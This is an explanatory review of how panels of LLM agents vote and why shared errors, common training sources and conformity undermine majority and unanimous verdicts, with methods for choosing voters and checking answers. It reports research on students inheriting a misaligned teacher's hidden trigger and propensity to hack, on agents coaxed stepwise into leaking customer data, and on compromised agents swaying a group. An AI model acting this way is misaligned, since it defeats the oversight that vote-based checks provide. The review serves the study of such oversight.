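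*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' ratings followed human ratings on 30 established moral scenarios but diverged when a few words were changed. People thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models mostly rated the two campaigns alike. The models also condemned traps for rats much as they condemned traps for cats.

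*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports another tendency that models share. They made different societies' values look more alike than global surveys do, and they rated most topics as more acceptable than survey respondents did. This could be a systematic deviation by one country's constructed standard, although it might match what a developer in another country intended.

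Some moral leanings differ between models. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from most major developers a questionnaire about the values behind moral judgments, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from a national sample of Americans, and the differences were larger for more capable models. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas involving protected attributes. All nine showed significant biases, but the groups they favoured varied with the type of model and the dilemma.

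*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) helps to reconcile these findings. Huang asked ten frontier models about 20 dilemmas in many equivalent forms, 1.35 million times in all. When the models rated each course of action on a scale, they ranked the dilemmas in broadly similar ways. When they had to choose between two answers, the form of the question also swayed them, in different directions for different models. On a scale where the largest possible bias is 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no bias towards either word, but a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

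A vote among copies of one model preserves such a pull because all the copies have it, while a mixed panel may cancel part of it. Another option is to ask each agent whether it approves of a request and whether it opposes it, then combine the answers. Huang found that the combined answers agreed well with the ratings. None of this affects the broadly shared ranking of the dilemmas.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and they concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up. If several models lean the same way on one questionnaire, the questionnaire itself may be part of the reason.

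### Leans that pass from model to model

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. If several agents learn from the same model, that model is a common cause of their votes. The agents can pick up its moral leanings even from text that contains no sign of a moral view.

Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 between models with the same starting weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and throw out every reply that contains anything besides numbers. Then they train a student on the remaining lists without telling it about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

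Nief and colleagues show that the effect is fragile. In one test with Qwen, training a student model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model raised the share of replies that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was only 12.9% when they removed the opening instruction that the student had seen in training. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the weights themselves unchanged. The effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

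Later experiments tested conduct rather than preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students picked up a hidden trigger and a propensity to hack in a task they carried out as agents, though the result was again sensitive to the exact set-up. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compared three ways of training a well-behaved student on a misaligned teacher. The student picked up some of the teacher's misbehaviour in all three, and filtering the data did not prevent this in the one method where researchers tried it.

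None of these experiments measured a vote. They show that 101 students of one teacher could all have learned to approve the same bad request, and that someone who read their training data might not notice. They leave open whether this happens in ordinary training, and the effect's dependence on matching instructions and on LoRA gives some reason to doubt that it happens often.

### When agents see one another's votes

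Once agents see one another's votes, those votes are no longer independent given the problem, because each vote also depends on how the other agents happened to vote.

The effect on the majority depends on how they influence one another. Suppose that the 101 agents first form separate opinions, and then each keeps copying one randomly chosen colleague until all agree. Copying is as likely to spread one opinion as another in proportion to its support, so the expected share of deviating agents never changes. The chance that everyone ends up deviating is therefore the deviation rate they started with. Now suppose that each agent instead adopts the majority view of five random colleagues and repeats this a few times. The probability that the final majority deviates is:

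| How the agents vote | Ordinary requests (10% deviate at first) | Affected class (70% deviate at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| After copying single colleagues until all agree | 10% | 70% |
| After following the majority of five colleagues | almost 0 | almost 100% |

If agents copy single colleagues, the whole group becomes only as reliable as one agent. Following local majorities leaves the verdict the same but changes how often individual agents deviate. After one round, the deviation rate on ordinary requests falls from 10% to about 0.9%, because influence corrects most of the random errors. On the affected class of requests, it rises from 70% to 84%, and to 97% after a second round. A vote that would have split about 71 to 30 then splits about 98 to 3, which removes almost all the dissent that might have prompted someone to look at the request.

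Researchers usually test whether language models follow a majority in this way by copying an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. His subjects compared the lengths of lines after hearing a unanimous group give an obviously wrong answer, and they went along with the group 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models against unanimous wrong majorities on nine tasks. Among models that could solve over 70% of the items unaided, conformity averaged about 10% when they answered directly and about 5% when they reasoned first. Larger models conformed less, but this was statistically clear only when they reasoned first. Each model conformed more on harder tasks, which are also the tasks where a wrong majority is most likely to form.

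*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested conformed to some degree. The models moved readily to answers close to their own but hardly at all to distant ones. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. The paper concludes that a few agents could move a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps. In the email example, agents that would refuse to send a customer's whole file might agree to send a name, then an address, then the rest.

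Influence can even create a bias that no agent has by itself. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a model played a naming game. In each round, two random agents chose a letter from a list, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last five rounds and didn't know that it belonged to a group. With ten letters to choose from, all the agents in a group came to use the same one, and for three of the four models tested this happened by about the fifteenth round.

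All the letters were equally good, so each should have won equally often. Some won much more often than others, even with Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had shown no significant preference in their first choices. To find out why, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M. Copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in the first round and 48.7% in the second, both consistent with no preference, but 56.3% in the third.

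The agents leaned toward M because of how they reacted to failure. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent chose M next with probability 0.85. After failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q next with probability only 0.45. This asymmetry was in the weights from the start, but it could appear only in agents that had a history. Later rounds reinforced it, because agents met partners who already favoured M and so succeeded more often with M.

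If the options were "approve" and "reject", testing each agent alone would find nothing wrong, but the group could still settle on "approve". Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test alignment in groups as well as in single agents. However, their game rewards agents for matching each other over many rounds, while agents who vote once and separately have neither that reward nor repeated rounds.

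Influence can also correct a systematic deviation, provided that agents who are right hold out better than agents who are wrong. Let x be the share of agents that deviate. When a deviating agent meets one that doesn't, suppose that the first changes its mind with probability a and the second with probability b. The expected change in x is then proportional to

$$x(1-x)(b-a)$$

If a is larger than b, the deviation tends to die out in a large group, even if 70% of the agents began with it. This asymmetry might arise when an agent can point to a clause in the confidentiality agreement, or when the group mixes strong and weak models, since the more accurate ones conform less. *CONCAT* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models that were confident in their first answer tended to resist wrong majorities. But agents trained to approve may be just as confident, and then b is at least as large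 as a.

Ashery and colleagues added agents that never changed their choice to groups that had already settled on a letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from as little as 2% in a group of Llama 3 copies to as much as 67% in a group of Llama 2 copies, and also depended on which letter they promoted. In some systems, a few stubborn agents could therefore correct a group's shared mistake or, if compromised, cause one.

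The pattern of communication among agents also affects their accuracy. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents checking facts in networks of different shapes. Conformity raised accuracy when the early majority was right and produced confident errors when it was wrong. Densely connected networks agreed faster but were more prone to cascades of such errors. Networks built around one central agent decided immediately, and their accuracy depended heavily on that agent, much as in the opinion-leader model.

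## Counting votes when errors are shared

Suppose nine agents unanimously approve 300 requests, of which 270 are harmless and 30 are harmful. A rule that accepts unanimous approvals is wrong 30 times, and a rule that rejects them is wrong 270 times. No rule that uses only the votes can do better than accepting them all, because the votes are identical in all 300 cases.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove a general version of this for yes/no questions. In the one-factor Gaussian model, with equally accurate and equally correlated voters, even the best possible rule for combining votes has the same error floor as a majority vote with unlimited voters. Getting below that floor takes different voters, or information that the votes don't contain.

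### Choosing voters whose errors differ

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that if the models' errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are shared, a panel of top models may repeat the same mistake. One of their examples is an exam question about the directions in which nerve cells transport material along their fibres. Four models from four developers, with an average accuracy of 72%, voted three to one for the correct answer. A panel of stronger models, with an average accuracy of 81%, answered incorrectly because nearly all its GPT models made the same mistake.

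Turkmen and colleagues choose panels by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the correct answer, X<sub>j</sub> the vote of model j and E<sub>j</sub> a record of whether that vote is wrong, and let S be the panel so far. If errors are equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no, adding model j gains

$$I(Y;X_j)-I(X_j;X_S)+I(E_j;E_S)$$

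I(Y; X<sub>j</sub>) is how much the model's vote reveals about Y by itself. I(X<sub>j</sub>; X<sub>S</sub>) is the overlap between its vote and the panel's votes, which reduces the value of adding the model. I(E<sub>j</sub>; E<sub>S</sub>) is the overlap between its errors and the panel's, which increases that value because a known pattern in the errors helps to work out which votes are wrong.

Suppose, for example, that three models are all right on 70% of yes/no questions, and that exactly two are wrong on the rest, with each of the three possible pairs wrong on 10%. Each model is then right 80% of the time, the correlation between votes is 0.375, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. But whenever the vote splits, the lone dissenter is right, so anyone who knows the pattern can answer every question correctly. Real patterns are much messier, and finding them requires questions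 with known answers.

The researchers tested the method with 12 models on 8,366 yes/no questions made from 4,183 medical exam questions. They used 80% of the yes/no questions to measure accuracy and shared errors, and the rest to test the panels. The method first picked GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, then Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of two other, more accurate OpenAI models. Latent correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 between models in the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models in different families.

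The selected five models were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong 16.9% of the time in one of the runs, so the selected five improved on it by only about 0.6 percentage points. The gains were also modest on film reviews, where the average latent correlation was 0.90.

Choosing models only for their differences doesn't work either. A rival method that penalized overlap but left out the error term soon added two models that were right only about two thirds of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) similarly defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than a mere spread of estimates.

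Larger panels can also do worse when there is too little data to learn how to combine their votes. On a general-knowledge test, the combined vote of six selected models was wrong 14.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for all 13 available models. For each pattern of votes, the researchers chose the answer that had usually been correct when the models had voted that way before. Thirteen yes/no votes can form 8,192 patterns, and the researchers had only 8,000 questions to learn from, so many patterns were rare or new.

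### Letting unsure voters abstain

A group's vote can also improve if its least reliable members abstain. Karge proves a jury theorem for this case in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*. Each agent has a fixed competence that it doesn't know, and it estimates this competence from practice tasks, learning after each one whether it was right. It votes on the final question only if it is confident enough that its competence exceeds 1/2. An agent that starts with no opinion about its competence and gets three of five practice tasks right is 66% confident, so it votes if the threshold is 50% and abstains if the threshold is 75%.

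In Karge's simulations, half of the agents have competence 0.75 and half 0.35, and each completes 19 practice tasks. With a threshold of 50%, an agent votes only if it got at least ten tasks right. By the binomial formula, about 99% of the strong agents vote and 9% of the weak ones. Votes are then right 72% of the time, compared with 55% when every agent votes. A majority among 50 agents is right about 99% of the time instead of 73%, counting ties as failures. A very high threshold backfires because even strong agents abstain.

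The test removes voters who are weak overall, but shared errors often come from strong ones. The model in an earlier example is right on 75% of questions overall but usually wrong on a quarter of them. Nearly all its copies pass the test, and they then vote on the misleading quarter too.

When errors are shared, an agent's confidence would help only if it fell on the particular questions that mislead the agent. Althoubi's 280 failed attempts to improve on a plain vote with confidence weights suggest that this is hard to achieve. Karge also cites a 2025 OpenAI study in which Kalai and colleagues argue that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards models for guessing when they should admit ignorance. Karge's own theorem assumes independent votes, and he leaves correlated votes and tests with real language models to future work.

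### Reading the reasoning

A vote count ignores how the agents reached their answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, use the reasoning that agents write before answering. Their system splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree that forks wherever agents diverge. At each fork, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the better support. In one arithmetic problem, it rejected a branch that mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes and another that counted a guest called Kate who wasn't in the problem.

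An auditor that knows how many agents took each branch may just pick the most popular one. The researchers therefore trained their auditor on forks where one branch led to the correct answer and another to a wrong one, and varied which branch was more popular.

The system was right 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote, averaged over four ways of organizing the agents and four sets of questions. On school mathematics, it recovered the correct answer on 65% of the questions where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, and it kept the correct answer on 97% of those where the majority was right. A model that judged the answers without the tree recovered 7% and kept 90%. At the system's rates, auditing gives more correct answers than a majority vote if recoverable questions are at least about 4% as common as questions the majority gets right.

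All the agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they were copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their majority vote was already right on 92% to 94% of the mathematics questions, and the gain shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

Auditing can't help if every agent reasons wrongly in the same way or if none has the correct answer. But often at least one agent is right when the majority is wrong. Kohli's panel was wrong on 280 of 1,000 questions, and at least one judge was right on 229 of those. The auditor still has to recognize the better argument, and an auditor that shares the majority's false belief will probably accept the step that rests on it. A false premise may be harder to spot than an arithmetic slip, which is visible on the page, because it can look like any other fact.

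### The surprisingly popular answer

Voters may also know how others will vote. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule that uses this knowledge. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted.

Suppose that 100 engineers review software whose documentation wrongly describes a function as safe. Forty read the code and find the flaw. They know that most colleagues rely on the documentation, so they expect only 25% of the group to find the flaw. The other 60 see no flaw and expect 10% to report one.

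| | Flaw | No flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the 40 who found it | 25% | 75% |
| Predicted by the 60 who didn't | 10% | 90% |
| Average prediction | 16% | 84% |
| Actual votes | 40% | 60% |
| Actual minus predicted | +24 | −24 |

The majority says there is no flaw, but "flaw" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) states that the 2017 paper shows the rule always finds the correct answer when there is an unlimited number of similar voters.

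Ai and colleagues adapt the rule to language models by replacing the models' predictions with frequencies estimated from many past questions. They estimate how often one model gives a certain answer when another gives the same or a different one, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They also shuffle each question's answer labels so that no label is more likely to be correct than another.

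They conclude that majority voting is better than this version of the rule. A simple case suggests why. Suppose that any two models agree on a yes/no question with probability r, and that h of N models vote yes. The predicted number of yes votes is then rh + (1 − r)(N − h), and the actual number exceeds it by

$$(1-r)(2h-N)$$

The number of yes votes minus the number predicted is positive exactly when more than half the models vote yes, so the rule never overturns the majority. If r is 0.9 and nine models vote 7 to 2 for "yes", the prediction is 6.5 yes votes, and "yes" still wins by half a vote. The engineers' predictions worked because they were about a specific tempting answer to a specific question. Averaging frequencies over questions with shuffled labels removes that information.

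Ai and colleagues explain this differently, arguing that language models are generally more capable than human crowds and so have less systematic bias for the rule to exploit. The errors that models share make this doubtful. Ai and colleagues also propose an inverse version of the rule and report that it beats majority voting on two standard benchmarks and a maternal-health dataset.

Asking models for real predictions might recover some of what the averaged frequencies lose. This would still work only if some models knew both the correct answer and that others would miss it. If all of them choose the same wrong answer, it gets 100% of the votes, and no prediction can be higher than that, so the rule can't favour the correct answer.

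### What unanimity is worth

When K independent voters all agree, the margin is K, so by the earlier formula for the odds they are right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^K},\qquad q=1-p$$

Five voters with p = 0.8 who agree are right with probability 0.999. Now suppose that some common cause makes all the voters wrong together with probability s, and that they otherwise vote independently. They are unanimously right with probability (1 − s)p<sup>K</sup> and unanimously wrong with probability (1 − s)q<sup>K</sup> + s, so a unanimous verdict is right with probability

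$$\frac{(1-s)\,p^K}{(1-s)(p^K+q^K)+s}$$

This can never exceed 1 − s. Even a 1% chance of a shared failure makes a large difference:

| Voters who all agree | p = 0.8, independent | p = 0.8, s = 0.01 | p = 0.95, independent | p = 0.95, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.9999 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.969 | above 0.9999 | 0.987 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.914 | above 0.9999 | 0.983 |
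| 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.533 | above 0.9999 | 0.973 |

When voters can share a failure, unanimity eventually becomes less convincing as the panel grows. Twenty independent voters with p = 0.8 would all be right only about 1.2% of the time. The shared failure happens 1% of the time, so a unanimous vote of twenty is almost as likely to come from the failure as from independent voters all being right. Sasahara and colleagues call this the paradox of unanimity and connect it to a 2016 paper by Gunn and colleagues.

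The decline is less steep when questions vary in difficulty, because even a large panel of good voters will usually agree on easy questions, but the limit set by shared failures remains. Kohli's nine judges were right in only 90.9% of their unanimous verdicts. Sasahara and colleagues describe experiments in which people, alone and in small groups, often treated correlated signals as independent, so users may well assume that a unanimous verdict is almost certainly right.

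### When a panel agrees too often

Sasahara and colleagues call a panel split if each side has at least two votes. To get the probability of a split among K independent advisers, they subtract the probabilities of the four outcomes with at most one dissenter on either side:

$$1-q^{K-1}(Kp+q)-p^{K-1}(Kq+p)$$

As the panel grows, a split becomes nearly certain, even while the majority becomes more reliable. With p = 0.6, a panel of six is as likely to split as to have a correct majority. If p is at least 0.8, a correct majority is always more likely than a split.

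A panel that splits less often than the formula predicts has what the paper calls a dissent deficit. The researchers simulated panels of 14 advisers with p = 0.7, using the one-factor Gaussian model for the correlated ones:

| Latent correlation | Panel splits | All 14 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1 question in 20 million |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 1 in 66 |

When a panel's errors are correlated, its users see less disagreement, and some of the added agreement is on wrong answers. At a latent correlation of 0.5, the panel splits only as often as about 6.6 independent advisers would.

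Anyone who runs a panel can check for a deficit of splits by recording the votes before combining them and comparing the share of splits with the formula. Estimating p requires questions with known answers. A deficit can also arise without any shared misconception, when questions vary in difficulty. If p is 0.51 on half of the questions and 0.89 on the other half, its average is 0.7, but a panel of 14 splits only 73% of the time, although its votes are independent given the question. Sorting questions by difficulty first helps, but that usually takes known answers too.

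A normal number of splits doesn't prove independence either. In one of the paper's examples, four advisers are all right on 50% of questions, split 2 to 2 on 40%, and are all wrong on 10%. The correlation between their votes is 0.37, yet they split 2 to 2 more often than equally accurate independent advisers, who would do so on 26% of questions.

The number of splits also doesn't show which side is right. Dissent is more useful when it comes with a reason. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that a system that presents a single answer should still show a minority's warning of a potentially serious risk. If one of 101 agents objects that the contractor has never signed a confidentiality agreement, somebody can look for the agreement regardless of how the other agents voted.

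### Evidence from outside the group

Running a program gives a different kind of evidence from asking one more model whether it works, because the model's opinion depends on its training as well as on the program. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from the correct answer to the test result without passing through anything the models share.

Suppose that shared errors limit confidence in a unanimous verdict to 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. More votes with the same common cause do not change the odds. Suppose also that 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones pass a test, and that these rates hold even when the models share a mistake. Passing the test multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which raises the probability that the verdict is correct to about 0.977. Passing a second test of the same quality, independent of the first given the correct answer, raises it to 0.995.

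A reliable check also makes rare correct answers useful. If a model gets a question right 15% of the time, a majority of 30 copies is almost certainly wrong, but at least one copy is right with probability above 0.99, and someone who can test each answer needs only one correct copy. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, a perfect check would have gained the 5 to 20 percentage points of accuracy that voting mostly missed.

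Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) note in *Consensus is Not Verification* that generating more answers improves results in mathematics and programming, where an external check can filter out the wrong ones. They asked whether polling could do the same for truthfulness in areas without a convenient check. Across five benchmarks, polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even at 25 times the cost.

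A check helps only if it doesn't share the voters' source of error. If a model that judges a grid by its totals also writes the tests for its program, the tests may expect the same wrong output. A manager who reads the same misleading file as the agents is one more voter with the same cause of error, but one who phones the contractor, or who wrote the policy on sharing files, has information that the agents lack.

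Such evidence usually costs more than another vote. Ai and colleagues treat the cost of a model's answer as negligible next to that of a human label. Several of the methods above also need such labels. Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 medical questions with known answers to choose their panels, and Karge's agents need feedback on every practice task. Software tests are easy to rerun once written, but a medical test may take days, and a forecast can be checked only after the event.

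Calling in a person only when the agents disagree saves money but leaves every unanimous error in place. Checking a random 100 of the unanimous verdicts from Kohli's judges would find about nine errors on average.
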